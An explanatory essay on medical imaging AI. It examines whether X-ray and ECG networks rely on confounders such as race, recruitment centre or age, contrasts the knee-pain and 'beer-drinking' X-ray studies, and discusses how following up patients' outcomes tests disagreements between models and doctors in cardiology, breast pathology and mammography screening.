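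Models trained to detect disease may or may not use the information about race in X-rays. Gichoya and colleagues took a network trained on disease, kept its internal features fixed, and trained a new final layer to predict race from them. The new layer could do so, and they concluded that such models risk relying on race in their diagnoses. A model that predicts pain from knee X-rays might also rely on race, since networks can recognise it in those images too.

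*Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) showed why race can be recoverable from a network's features even when the network doesn't use it to predict disease. Suppose a network has two internal features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, which vary independently and by the same amount. If the disease depends on $x_1+x_2$ and race on $x_1-x_2$, both can be read from the same two features. But the sum is uncorrelated with the difference, so the disease prediction doesn't use race. A new final layer can recover race only by combining the features differently from the original layer.

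Glocker and colleagues studied more than 300,000 scans from two American collections and confirmed that error rates differed between racial groups. Part of the difference disappeared when they resampled the test data so that the groups matched in size, age and frequency of disease. In one collection, for example, Black patients were on average five to eight years younger than the others, and fewer of their scans showed pleural effusion. Neither an unequal error rate nor the presence of race in a model's features is therefore enough to show that the model uses race.

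The enlarged-heart experiment by Brown and colleagues is more direct because it changed how strongly the networks encoded race. Networks that encoded race more strongly were less fair, which suggests that race influenced the predictions in that case. Some of the networks were fairer than the original and detected enlarged hearts just as well.

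## Two studies of the same knee X-rays

Two research teams trained the same type of network, ResNet-18, on the same collection of knee X-rays and drew opposite lessons. Emma Pierson and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* in 2021 that their network had picked up signs of painful knee disease that the standard grading system misses. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks to predict which patients avoided beer or refried beans, and presented the networks' success as a warning against such claims.

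The X-rays come from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, an American study that followed 4,796 people who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. Osteoarthritis is a disease in which the joint gradually breaks down. Participants were 45 to 79 years old when they joined at one of five centres, and they came back for further X-rays and questionnaires.

### The grade and the pain it leaves unexplained

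Radiologists usually describe the severity of knee osteoarthritis with the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, which runs from 0 (no visible disease) to 4 (severe) and depends on signs such as bony spurs and a narrowed gap between the bones. A grade of 2 or more counts as osteoarthritis. The scale dates from a 1957 paper. Grote and Keeling (2022) note in *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* that the scale's developers worked with a white British population that lived differently from today's American patients.

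The grade is a poor guide to pain. Some people with badly damaged knees have little pain, and others with nearly normal X-rays have severe pain. Black patients also report more pain than other patients with the same grade. The extra pain might come from something outside the knee, such as stress or heavier work, or from damage inside the knee that the grade doesn't record. The two causes need different treatments, since surgery can only help with the knee itself.

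Training a network to reproduce the grade can't settle this question, because the network would learn to ignore whatever the grade leaves out. Pierson and colleagues therefore trained theirs on patients' own reports of pain. Radiologists don't influence these reports, but stress does, so they aren't a pure measure of the knee's condition either.

### Predicting pain

The pain score runs from 0 to 100, and lower scores mean more pain. The network received an X-ray of both knees and had to predict the score for one of them. To steer it towards medically relevant features, the researchers also had it predict the grade and 18 other signs that radiologists had recorded. For each case, training reduced the loss

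$$\big(Y_{\text{true}}-Y_{\text{predicted}}\big)^2+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{19}\big(C^{(j)}_{\text{true}}-C^{(j)}_{\text{predicted}}\big)^2$$

where $Y$ is the pain score, the $C^{(j)}$ are the radiologists' 19 measurements, and $\lambda$ sets how much these count. The final score was the combined prediction of five such networks.

After exclusions for missing data, 4,172 patients remained. The researchers trained the model on 2,877 of them and set aside the other 1,295, who supplied 11,320 observations (one for each knee at each visit). They didn't analyse this held-out group until they had finalised the training procedure.

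| | Radiologists' grade | Network's score |
|---|---|---|
| Variance in pain explained | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Racial gap accounted for | 9% | 43% |
| Income gap accounted for | 16% | 32% |
| Education gap accounted for | 8% | 30% |

Black patients' pain scores were on average 10.6 points lower than other patients'. To find out how much of this gap a measure of severity accounts for, the researchers fitted the equation

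$$\text{pain score}=a+b\times\text{group}+c\times\text{severity}$$

where "group" is 1 for Black patients and 0 for everyone else, so that $b$ is the gap between patients with equal severity. It was 9.7 points when severity meant the radiologists' grade and 6.1 points when it meant the network's score.

Neither measure predicts an individual's pain well. Compared with guessing the average for everyone, a measure that explains 16% of the variance reduces the typical error by about 8%, and one that explains 10% reduces it by about 5%. Such a weak measure can still account for much of the gap between two groups, because individual errors largely cancel when averaged over a group.

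### What the checks ruled out

Pierson and colleagues tested whether the network's advantage came from giving finer scores than a five-step grade. They sorted its scores into five bins of the same sizes as the grades. The binned score still explained 0.15 of the variance, and it agreed with the radiologists' grade for only 49% of knees, so the network was ranking the knees differently.

The network might also have weighted signs that radiologists already use differently from how they do. The 19 recorded measurements explained 73% of the variation in its score. But controlling for them didn't weaken the link between the score and pain (the coefficient was 0.94 before and 0.95 after), so the link came from something the records didn't contain. However, the records were incomplete. Apart from the grade and the narrowing of the joint, radiologists had recorded the signs only for participants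 who developed osteoarthritis in at least one knee during the study, and the researchers entered zero for everyone else. The network could therefore have been using ordinary signs in mildly affected knees that nobody had graded.

Body mass was an obvious possible explanation, since an X-ray shows something of a patient's size and heavier people tend to have more knee pain. But the network's score predicted pain better than the grade did within each of four ranges of body mass index. In another analysis, the researchers controlled for body mass, age, sex, recruitment centre, visit, past injuries, smoking, drinking and several other factors at once. The coefficient fell from 0.94 to 0.77, so these factors explain part of the score's success but far from all of it.

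To look for image artefacts, the researchers covered small regions of an X-ray one at a time and measured how much the prediction changed. The joint and its surroundings had the most influence. This rules out a marker in the corner of the film as the main cue, but little else. Sourget and colleagues warn that a network can use the wrong feature within the right region.

The check on the recruitment centre was stronger. Pierson and colleagues retrained the network on four centres and tested it on the fifth, leaving out each centre in turn. On average, the network explained 0.13 of the variance in pain at the unfamiliar centre and accounted for 31% of the racial gap, compared with 0.10 and 7% for the grade. A network that had only learned how pain differed between its training centres would have predicted pain poorly at a new one. But all five centres took part in the same study, so this is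 a milder test than trying the network at an unrelated hospital.

The score also predicted later outcomes. Among patients with the same pain at the start, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 1.5 times the odds of severe pain at follow-up visits and 0.07 standard deviations more worsening in the radiologists' grade. The extra worsening is small, but it is evidence of something physical, because stress alone probably would not change how a knee looks on an X-ray.

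### The race check

Black patients in this study reported more pain, so a network that recognises race from a knee X-ray could use race to improve its predictions. Pierson and colleagues tested this by controlling for race, income and education. The coefficient fell only from 0.94 to 0.83, and the score predicted pain better than the grade within every racial, income and education group. This shows that the network did more than recognise each patient's group.

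The result doesn't show that 43% of the gap comes from the knee. Suppose that visible damage is equally common in both groups and equally painful, but that stress lowers Black patients' scores by a further 10 points. A network that can detect both damage and race will make smaller errors if it subtracts 10 points from its prediction for every Black patient. When researchers compare patients with equal predictions, the gap disappears, although none of it came from the knee. The prediction also remains correlated with pain after controlling for race, because it still follows the damage within each group.

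Retraining the network without Black patients is a better test, because it then has no examples from which to learn the subtraction. Pierson and colleagues did this and compared the result with five networks trained on diverse sets of the same size. The network trained without Black patients reduced the racial gap by roughly a fifth, which is 2.3 times as much as the grade did. On average, the other five reduced it 4.9 times as much as the grade.

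Pierson and colleagues attribute the difference to the diverse training data, from which a network can learn signs of pain that a less varied group wouldn't show. That may be right, but the same difference would appear if the diverse networks had learned to subtract points for race. The evidence that the knee explains about a fifth of the gap is therefore better than the evidence that it explains 43%. Even the smaller figure is not certain, because low income was more common among Black participants (63% against 34%), and the network could have learned cues to income from the other patients.

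A comparison with magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) adds to the doubt. For the 22% of observations that had an MRI scan, radiologists' readings of the scans explained 14% of the variance in pain but only 2% of the racial gap. The network's score explained 20% of the variance and 52% of the gap. MRI shows cartilage and other soft tissue that X-rays show poorly or not at all, so if hidden damage caused the gap, one might expect the MRI readings to explain more of it. The researchers had reduced each reading to ten yes-or-no answers, so they may have lost the relevant detail. But we would also expect this result if the network's score depended partly on race.

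### Beans and beer

Hill and colleagues chose tasks they thought a network shouldn't be able to do. Their networks still predicted from the X-rays which patients avoided refried beans (AUC 0.63) and which avoided beer (AUC 0.73).

To compare this with the pain study, we can convert the AUC into a share of variance. If the network's scores form bell curves of equal width for drinkers and abstainers, an AUC of 0.73 means that the averages of the two curves are about 0.87 standard deviations apart. Call this distance $d$. If the groups are also equally large, the share of variance is

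$$r^2=\frac{d^2}{d^2+4}=\frac{0.87^2}{0.87^2+4}\approx 0.16$$

The result for beer is the same as the pain network's. It would be lower if one group were much larger than the other, and the figure for refried beans is only about 0.05. But a network can still predict beer drinking about as well as pain, so the pain network's accuracy is not much evidence that it found something in the knee.

Hill and colleagues traced the predictions to several confounders. According to *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, an article by Dartmouth Health, the hospital group where the researchers work, these included differences in X-ray equipment and clinical centre. The networks could also use clues to race and sex, and could learn the year an X-ray was taken. In a related conference paper, *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) trained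 a network that identified the centre with over 95% accuracy, and found that patients and their outcomes differed significantly between centres. If people in one city drink more beer than people in another, recognising the centre helps to predict who drinks.

The researchers tried to remove these cues with little success. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* reports that when they removed the influence of the machine's manufacturer or the centre, the networks picked up other subtle patterns. Hill likewise told Dartmouth Health that a network prevented from learning one cue will learn another that it had previously ignored. When several cues are linked to the answer, a network that loses the most useful one can still improve its predictions by learning the next.

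Hill and colleagues wrote that a network's ability to learn a variable "merely establishes potential" and doesn't mean that the network uses the variable in another task. Their results therefore show that cues to the centre and the year were available in the pain network's training images, but not that the network relied on them.

### Comparing the checks

| Possible cue | Pain study | Beans and beer |
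|---|---|---|
| Centre | Controlled for it; also tested on a centre left out of training | Koback and colleagues identified it with over 95% accuracy |
| Sex | Controlled for it | Possible cue |
| Race | Controlled for it; also retrained without Black patients | Possible cue |
| Equipment | No separate control | Confounder; removing it exposed other cues |
| Date | Controlled for the visit, but not the calendar year | A network could predict the year |
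| Location in the image | The joint had the most influence | Maps of influential regions were misleading |

The last row weakens the pain study's check for artefacts. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* describes the maps for refried beans as spurious. Since a map can look reasonable even when the task is impossible, a reasonable-looking map can't be strong evidence that a model's result is real.

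The two teams also dealt with confounders differently. Hill and colleagues tried to stop their networks from using a cue, which left them free to use another. Pierson and colleagues let the network use whatever it found, then checked whether its score still predicted pain among patients who were alike in the recorded factors. This avoids substitute cues, but it works only for factors that someone has recorded and entered correctly. For example, it would miss a difference between two X-ray machines at the same centre if one mostly served patients in more pain.

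Applying the pain study's controls to the beer network would make the comparison much more informative. If the network's score no longer predicted beer drinking among patients of the same sex, age, size, race and centre, that would show the controls can expose a false discovery. If the score still predicted it, passing these controls could hardly be enough to establish that a discovery is real.

### Is the beer result false?

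A network that predicts beer drinking in patients it has never seen has found a real correlation, at least within this study, but this doesn't show that beer changes the knee. X-rays also contain information about the patient unrelated to joint disease, and Cooke and colleagues note that networks can accurately estimate age, sex and body size from medical images. All three might be related to what people drink.

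Sex alone could help a network considerably in predicting who avoids beer. Suppose that 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women drink beer, and that a network detects only the patient's sex and gives every woman a higher score for avoiding beer than every man. The 110 abstainers and 90 drinkers form 9,900 pairs of one abstainer and one drinker. The network ranks the 70 × 60 = 4,200 pairs of a female abstainer and a male drinker correctly, and the 40 × 30 = 1,200 pairs of a male abstainer and a female drinker incorrectly. The other 4,500 pairs are ties.

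$$\text{AUC}=\frac{4{,}200+\tfrac{1}{2}\times 4{,}500}{9{,}900}\approx 0.65$$

With these invented figures, a network would need only a little more information, perhaps about age or the centre, to reach 0.73.

Testing the beer network at a new hospital should expose any link between beer drinking and one centre's X-ray machine. But the link between beer drinking and sex should hold wherever men drink more beer than women, so external validation would partly confirm the network, as it would a chest X-ray model that relies on chest tubes.

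Whether the network has made a discovery depends on what is being claimed. The network may be able to guess who drinks beer, but it doesn't follow that beer changes the knee in a way that X-rays show. To test that second claim, researchers could compare drinkers and abstainers who are alike in sex, age and size, or X-ray the same people before and after they give up beer.

The claim about pain is more plausible from the start, because knee damage commonly causes knee pain, and there is no comparable reason to expect an X-ray to show whether someone eats beans. We can therefore ask for less evidence that the network detects some painful damage. But this plausibility doesn't help us decide how much of the racial gap the damage explains, which is the more surprising part of the claim.

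### Reactions and later evidence

Many readers treated the pain study as a discovery. The Health Policy Institute of Ohio's *Using patient feedback in healthcare artificial intelligence could reduce health disparities* (2021) quotes an article in which Said Ibrahim, who studies health inequalities and had no part in the research, called the study a signal to radiologists to re-evaluate their methods. AuntMinnie's *Can AI help improve racial disparities in healthcare?* reports that he and a co-author, Pronovost, also cited it as an example of how artificial intelligence could help detect unequal diagnosis.

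Patients with higher grades are more likely to get a knee replacement, so the choice of score could affect who gets surgery. Pierson and colleagues simulated a rule under which severely painful knees with a high severity score would be considered for surgery. Using the network's score instead of the grade raised the share of Black patients' knees that qualified from 11% to 22%. They called this analysis speculative because they had no data on how surgeons decide or on whether the additional patients would benefit.

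Grote and Keeling object that the pain study assumes, without offering a causal explanation, that the gap comes from inside the knee. They also suggest that the network may be less accurate for white patients than for Black patients, though they acknowledge that this is speculation. Their first point matters more to the claim of a discovery, and Pierson and colleagues largely concede it. They say they couldn't determine which features of the knee the network used, and that others need to validate the findings in independent populations.

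The unknown features needn't be new to medicine. The radiologist Judy Gichoya, whose team studied how networks recognise race, suggested that "it's something we do see, but in the wrong way", according to Health Imaging's *AI sees pain points in x-rays radiologists can’t, particularly in Black patients*. For example, radiologists may notice a small bony spur but give it too little weight. The check against known signs could have missed such a feature, because nobody had recorded most of those signs in the healthier participants.

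Another approach is to start from features that already have names. *Uncovering associations between data-driven learned qMRI biomarkers and chronic pain* describes 18 models that predict chronic knee pain from measurements of the bones in MRI scans. If one of these models does well, researchers know which measurement it used. But this approach can't find a sign that nobody thought of measuring.

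A much larger collection now makes an independent test possible. *Emory Knee Radiograph Dataset* (Price, Adleberg and colleagues, 2024) describes 503,261 knee X-rays of 83,011 patients from four hospitals, with pain scores from ordinary care. About 40% of the patients are Black, compared with 16% or 17% in the pain study. Average knee pain, on a scale from 0 to 10, was 4.7 for Black patients and 3.6 for white patients. However, the Kellgren–Lawrence grades come from software, which matched human graders for 75.9% of knees in another collection. A fair comparison between a new network and radiologists would need grades from radiologists.

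In *Leveraging Pre-trained Medical Image Embeddings for Knee Pain Score Prediction*, Chavoshi, Dapamede and colleagues (2025) trained several kinds of model to predict pain, using 33,138 of these images from 17,157 patients. The predictions were off by 2.0 to 2.2 points on average, with similar results across age groups, sexes and races. Gichoya is a co-author. This study is the closest thing to a replication, but it used new models and did not compare them with the grade alone or report how much of the racial gap their predictions accounted for. It supports the idea that knee X-rays can help predict pain, but does not test the more surprising claim.

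Alkhatatbeh, Alkhatatbeh and colleagues (2026), in *Racial disparities in pain and total knee arthroplasty across knee osteoarthritis phenotypes*, found the same pattern that the pain study set out to explain. They sorted 20,030 Emory patients with osteoarthritis into three groups by age, grade, pain and other illnesses. In one group, pain averaged 8.1 out of 10, far worse than the grade would suggest. Black patients made up 54% of this group but only 29% and 31% of the other two. After adjustment for grade, pain, age, sex and race, this group had knee replacements at a lower rate than the older group with the most visible damage. Because the analysis relied on the standard grade, it can't show whether the extra pain came from damage that the grade misses.

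*Learning Unbiased Image Segmentation* (2023) also provides indirect evidence that networks respond differently to the knees of different groups. It found racial and gender bias in models that outline the bones in knee X-rays. Such differences are compatible with both undetected damage and a network that partly detects race.

Researchers could better separate these two explanations by applying the original network, trained without Black patients, unchanged to the Emory X-rays. If the network accounted for much more of the racial gap than radiologists' grades did, the result would be hard to explain by either the Osteoarthritis Initiative's centres or a learned link between race and pain.

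## Patient outcomes as a check on disagreements between model and doctor

The pain study replaced the radiologists' grade with patients' reports of pain, but stress also affects those reports. Later illness or death is usually a firmer standard. If a model classifies a patient as ill and a doctor considers the patient healthy, researchers can wait and see what happens to the patient. They don't have to recognise the sign that the model used, whereas the reviewers in the ImageNet audits did.

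### A fivefold risk that is only age

Suppose doctors examine 10,000 people, diagnose a disease in 1,000 and clear the other 9,000. A model agrees with every diagnosis but also flags 600 of the people the doctors cleared. Its accuracy against the doctors' labels is 94%. That score would be the same whether all 600 had early-stage disease or none did, so it can't show whether the model is better than the doctors.

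To find out whether the model's category is better than the doctors', researchers have to follow the disputed cases. Suppose the model flags 600 of 9,000 people whom doctors had put in the same category. If 61 of the flagged people later fall ill, compared with 172 of the other 8,400, their risk is 10.2%, about five times the 2.0% risk of the rest.

This looks like a discovery, but suppose that 500 of the flagged people are old, compared with 800 of the rest.

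| | Flagged | Fell ill | Not flagged | Fell ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 500 | 60 (12%) | 800 | 96 (12%) |
| Young | 100 | 1 (1%) | 7,600 | 76 (1%) |
| All | 600 | 61 (10.2%) | 8,400 | 172 (2.0%) |

Among people of the same age, flagged patients have the same risk as unflagged ones. The model has only detected age, which was already in the patients' records. As with chest tubes, testing the model at another hospital would not reveal this. Researchers have to control for age and any other factor that might explain the flag.

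### Heart traces that contradict a scan

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. It is cheap and routine, but doctors don't normally use it to judge how strongly the heart pumps. They use an echocardiogram for that, which is an ultrasound scan that gives the ejection fraction. The ejection fraction is the share of the blood in the heart's main pumping chamber that leaves with each beat.

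Attia, Kapa and colleagues (2019), in *Screening for cardiac contractile dysfunction using an artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiogram*, used paired ECGs and scans from 44,959 Mayo Clinic patients to train a network to recognise, from the ECG alone, an ejection fraction of 35% or less, a sign of a seriously weakened heart. On 52,870 other patients, the network had an AUC of 0.93. It detected 86.3% of the weak hearts and correctly cleared 85.7% of the others. Since only about 8% of the patients had a weak heart, these rates imply roughly 7,000 false alarms and 3,600 correct ones. The scan therefore showed an ejection fraction above 35% in about two-thirds of the patients the network flagged.

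The researchers then found that, among patients whose scans had shown no such weakness, those the network had flagged later developed it at about four times the rate of the others (hazard ratio 4.1, 95% confidence interval 3.3 to 5.0). A hazard ratio compares how quickly an event occurs in two groups, counting only people who have not yet had it, and 1 means no difference. The cardiology news site DAIC (2019) quotes Friedman, one of the researchers, as saying that the network was presumably identifying subtle changes in the ECG "that occur before heart muscle weakness".

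A more ordinary explanation is that the label was crude. If the model flags a heart with an ejection fraction of 36%, that counts as a false alarm, though the heart is hardly healthy. A review, *AI Applications in Electrocardiography for Ischemic and Structural Heart Disease*, reports that 59% of the false alarms had an ejection fraction between 35% and 49%. Its other figures imply about 44%, but on either figure, much of the apparent disagreement was over where to draw the line. The crude label may not explain the fourfold risk, because Attia and colleagues describe the patients they followed as having an initially normal ejection fraction.

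Other teams have found similar results with different networks. In *Detection of Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction from Electrocardiographic Images*, Sangha, Nargesi and colleagues (2022) trained a network at Yale to read images of ECG printouts, using an ejection fraction cutoff of 40%. Patients it flagged despite an acceptable scan had a hazard ratio of 3.9 for later heart weakness. *Artificial intelligence-based identification of left ventricular systolic dysfunction from 12-lead electrocardiograms* tested an existing model on 42,291 pairs of ECGs and scans at the Heart Center Leipzig and also found a fourfold risk.

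Two studies looked at deaths and other serious events. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiography Predicts Left Ventricular Dysfunction and Future Cardiovascular Outcomes* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2022), a study from Taiwan, balanced its training data by age and sex. This makes age a less useful cue but doesn't guarantee that the network won't use it. Naser and colleagues (2024) studied 100,586 patients who had both tests and adjusted the result for age and sex. Of these patients, 7% had an abnormal ECG score but a normal ejection fraction.

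| Study | Later event | Hazard ratio, flagged against unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Attia and colleagues | Weak heart | 4.1 (3.3–5.0) |
| Sangha and colleagues | Weak heart | 3.9 (3.3–4.7) |
| Chen and colleagues | Major cardiovascular event | 1.50 (1.37–1.64) |
| Chen and colleagues | Cardiovascular death | 1.88 (1.44–2.47) |
| Naser and colleagues | Death from any cause | 1.64 (1.55–1.73) |

Naser and colleagues' result is the best evidence against the age calculation, because a model that had detected only age and sex would have a hazard ratio near 1 after the adjustment. *Artificial intelligence analysis of the single-lead ECG predicts long-term clinical outcomes*, which followed 1,007 patients for two years, shows how much such adjustments matter. Major cardiovascular events were 2.9 times as common in flagged patients (34.2% against 11.9%), but the adjusted hazard ratio was only 1.93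 (1.39 to 2.69).

### What the heart models had found

Naser and colleagues also examined the disputed scans for other problems, such as faulty valves or high pressure in the lungs, and found at least one in 97% of them. All the patients had been sent for a scan, so many of the unflagged ones probably had some abnormality too, but the flagged ones had more. The developers had trained the network to detect hearts with a low ejection fraction, but it learned the broader category of hearts with something wrong with them.

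Models trained on other heart conditions show the same tendency. *Comprehensive clinical application analysis of artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms* compared networks that each detect a different valve disease. The networks' predictions correlated strongly with one another (0.58 to 0.84), although the diseases were much less correlated (0.06 to 0.49). A positive result for one valve disease may therefore indicate little more than that the patient has some form of heart disease.

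So the ECG contains information about the heart that the ejection fraction omits, but a cardiologist could have found most of it by reading the rest of the scan. The model is most likely to have found something new in the 3% of flagged patients, about 200 people, whose scans were entirely normal. Their mortality was similar to that of unflagged patients with an abnormal scan, which suggests that the flag was informative for them too.

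Follow-up can also favour the label. *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiogram model for predicting heart failure with preserved ejection fraction* tested a model for a form of heart failure in which the ejection fraction stays normal. Over a median of four years, these shares of patients died of heart disease or went to hospital with heart failure:

| | Model positive | Model negative |
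|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed with the disease | 5.3% | 2.5% |
| Not diagnosed | 0.5% | 0.2% |

Patients whom the doctors had diagnosed and the model had cleared did five times worse than patients whom the model had flagged and the doctors had not diagnosed, so the diagnosis was the better guide when the two disagreed. A comparison like that of Attia and colleagues uses only the bottom row, the patients without a diagnosis. In that row the model looks successful, because flagged patients did 2.5 times worse than unflagged ones, though the percentages rest on few events. The model added something to the diagnosis but would have been a poor replacement for it. To claim that a model's category is better than the doctors', researchers need to follow both the patients whom only the doctors diagnosed and those whom only the model flagged.

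The category may also shift with the population. *External validation of a deep learning electrocardiogram algorithm to detect ventricular dysfunction* applied the Mayo Clinic's model to 4,277 adults in two Russian cities, of whom only 0.6% had a weak heart. The model's ranking of patients partly carried over, with an AUC of 0.82, but its original cut-off for flagging them did not, and detected only 26.9% of the weak hearts, or about 7 of 26.

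### Outcomes that doctors recorded for only some patients

The fourfold risks in Rochester, Yale and Leipzig all concern heart weakness found on a later scan, and patients get a later scan only if a doctor orders one. Suppose that 5% of flagged patients and 5% of unflagged patients develop a weak heart. The flagged patients have more palpitations, so doctors rescan 80% of them but only 20% of the others. The records will then show new weakness in 4% of the flagged patients and 1% of the rest, a fourfold difference caused entirely by how often doctors rescanned each group.

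The Leipzig study counted only patients who had another scan at least three months later. In the example, this would give the correct answer of 5% in both groups. But if doctors rescan unflagged patients only when they seem seriously ill, the unflagged group will look sicker than it is, which will make the model look worse. Without knowing why doctors ordered the scans, it is hard to tell even the direction of the error.

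Short follow-up adds to the uncertainty. *Artificial Intelligence–Enabled ECG Screening for LVSD in LBBB* studied patients with left bundle branch block, a delay in the heart's electrical signal. Later scans found a weak heart in 38% of the patients the model had flagged despite a normal result, compared with 8.5% of those it had cleared. The median follow-up was 117 days, so some of these hearts may have been close to the cutoff for a weak heart from the start.

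Deaths are a better outcome in this respect because they don't depend on a doctor's decision to look for them. This is a reason to give more weight to the hazard ratios for death, which are 1.5 to 1.9, than to those around 4. But many deaths have nothing to do with the heart, which lowers the ratio even for a good model.

Another solution is to enrol people from the general population and follow all of them. *Predicting Heart Failure From 12-Lead ECGs Using AI* (Desai, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) pooled 14,126 participants from three American studies of this kind. People with a positive ECG result at the start were 10 to 20 times as likely to develop heart failure as people with a negative one. The ECG models also improved on PREVENT-HF, a standard risk score that takes age into account, so they were detecting more than age. But the positive group could include people whose weak hearts a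 scan would have shown on the first day, so the study did not isolate cases where the model and the doctor disagreed.

### Tissue around a breast tumour

Pathologists grade breast cancer by looking under the microscope at the epithelial cells, the ones that become cancerous. They assess three features: whether the cells form tubes, how abnormal their nuclei look, and how many are dividing. The method goes back to the 1920s and ignores the stroma, the supporting tissue around the cancer cells.

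Beck, Sangoi and colleagues (2011), in *Systematic Analysis of Breast Cancer Morphology Uncovers Stromal Features Associated with Survival*, built a program called C-Path that measured 6,642 features of both kinds of tissue. They trained it to predict whether a patient would be alive five years after surgery, so the labels did not depend on the pathologists' grade. The training images came from 248 patients in the Netherlands, and the test images came from 286 patients in Vancouver, who were older on average and had more advanced disease.

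After adjustment for age, tumour size, grade and other factors, the score's hazard ratio for death was 1.78 (1.11 to 2.86) in the Dutch group and 1.54 (1.02 to 2.32) in Vancouver. In the Dutch group, each patient's score came from a model trained on other patients. Among patients whom pathologists had given the same middle grade, again a single human category, the score also separated those with better survival from those with worse.

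Eleven features contributed reliably to the score, and three of them described the stroma. A model using only these three predicted survival in Vancouver about as well as the full model. In the tumours with the best outlook, large areas of stroma were separate from large areas of epithelium, much as in a normal breast. In the tumours with the worst outlook, thin cords of cancer cells ran throughout the stroma. Unlike the developers of the ECG models, Beck and colleagues could describe part of what their program had found, and a pathologist could look for it. They had no biological explanation for one of the features, how long and round stromal nuclei border on each other. Yuan, Failmezger and Rueda later reported that a different measure of how stromal cells are arranged also predicted survival independently.

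The evidence for C-Path is weaker than it looks from the hazard ratios alone. Both confidence intervals come close to 1. The program first had to tell epithelium from stroma, and pathologists had trained it to do this on images from both cities. The researchers left the Canadian patients whose images were used in this training out of the Vancouver test. Even so, when they trained this step on Dutch images only, the score was no longer a statistically significant predictor of survival in Vancouver.

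The score also varied within a single tumour. For 69% of the 190 patients with two tissue samples, the program put both samples in the same risk group, high or low. It classified about 22% of the Vancouver patients as high-risk. If it classified single samples as high-risk equally often, two unrelated samples would fall in the same group $0.78^2+0.22^2\approx 66\%$ of the time. Beck and colleagues attribute the variation to real differences between parts of a tumour. In support of this, the predictions worked well for patients with several samples but not for patients with only one.

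### Treatment that changes the outcome

Doctors base treatment on a tumour's grade, which makes it hard to compare the grade's predictive power fairly with that of a sign nobody acts on. Suppose that without chemotherapy 40% of patients with high-grade tumours and 20% of those with low-grade tumours would die. Doctors give chemotherapy only to the high-grade patients, and it halves their deaths. Then 20% die in both groups, and grade appears unrelated to survival. A pattern in the stroma that no doctor knows about would keep all its predictive power.

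Beck and colleagues included chemotherapy and mastectomy in their analysis of the Dutch patients, and mastectomy in their analysis of the Canadian patients. This partly accounts for differences in treatment, but it can't fully show how the grade would have performed if everyone had received the same treatment. The evidence that C-Path predicted survival is therefore stronger than the evidence that it did so better than the grade.

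Once doctors start to use a model, treatment distorts the comparison in the opposite direction. If patients with a suspicious ECG get drugs that protect their hearts, fewer of them will develop a weak heart, and the flags will look like false alarms. Follow-up avoids this distortion only while nobody acts on the flags, and ignoring them becomes hard to justify as the evidence for them improves. A randomised trial avoids the problem by comparing patients whose doctors have the model's help with patients whose doctors don't.

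### Mammograms that radiologists read as clear

Breast screening routinely produces cases where a model and a doctor disagree. An interval cancer is a cancer that doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. Researchers can run a model on the earlier mammogram to see whether the model would have flagged it.

*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* did this with images from Norway's national programme and a commercial model that scores each examination from 1 to 10. For about 45% of the interval cancers, the model had given the top score to the examination that radiologists read as clear. In a Swedish trial with the same model, roughly a tenth of all examinations got this score. If the share was similar in Norway, interval cancers were about seven times as common after a top score as after a lower one.

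The Norwegian study also compared two versions of the model. The newer one gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the share barely changed, from 45.0% to 44.5%. The model had improved at detecting cancers that radiologists found but not those they missed, and a test against the radiologists' findings alone would have shown only the improvement.

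A high score on an earlier image doesn't prove that the cancer was visible there. The model might have marked a harmless spot in the other breast, or reacted to dense tissue, which both raises the risk of cancer and hides tumours. Some programmes therefore have radiologists review the disputed cases straight away. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which examinations above a set score went to the radiologists' consensus meeting even if neither reader had flagged them. Such a review shows which of the model's flags radiologists accept on a second look, but the ones they still reject need follow-up.

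### The MASAI trial

The Swedish MASAI trial is the largest randomised test of such a model in screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports its final results for 105,915 women. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in Sweden. In the other, the model assigned high-scoring mammograms to two radiologists and the rest to one, and marked suspicious areas for them. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* gives the figures for cancers found at screening.

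| | With AI | Without AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 | 1.29 (1.09–1.51) |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 | 0.88 (0.65–1.18) |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% | |
| Share of healthy women cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% | |

The trial mainly aimed to show that AI support did not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. It succeeded, because the upper end of the confidence interval is an 18% increase. This is a useful result given that radiologists had 44% less reading to do, but it doesn't show that AI support lowers the rate. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* states that AI support reduces later diagnoses by 12%, but the data are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase.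 The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48), though Gommers and colleagues present these counts only descriptively.

Randomisation removes the problem in the age calculation, since the median age was almost identical in the two groups. However, MASAI compared two ways of organising screening, not the model's judgement with the radiologists'. Radiologists saw the model's scores and made the final decision, so an alarm they dismissed had no effect on the woman's care. To find out who was right in those cases, researchers would have to count the cancers among the women whose alarms the radiologists dismissed.

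### Cancers that would never have caused harm

Some cancers grow so slowly that the patient would die of something else without ever noticing them. Finding one is called overdiagnosis, and it leads to treatment that can only do harm. A biopsy can't rule out overdiagnosis, because it shows whether the cells are cancerous but not how the cancer would have progressed. Since doctors treat nearly every breast cancer they find, they rarely learn what would have happened to a particular patient without treatment. A model that flagged many harmless cancers would therefore seem to be correcting the radiologists' mistakes.

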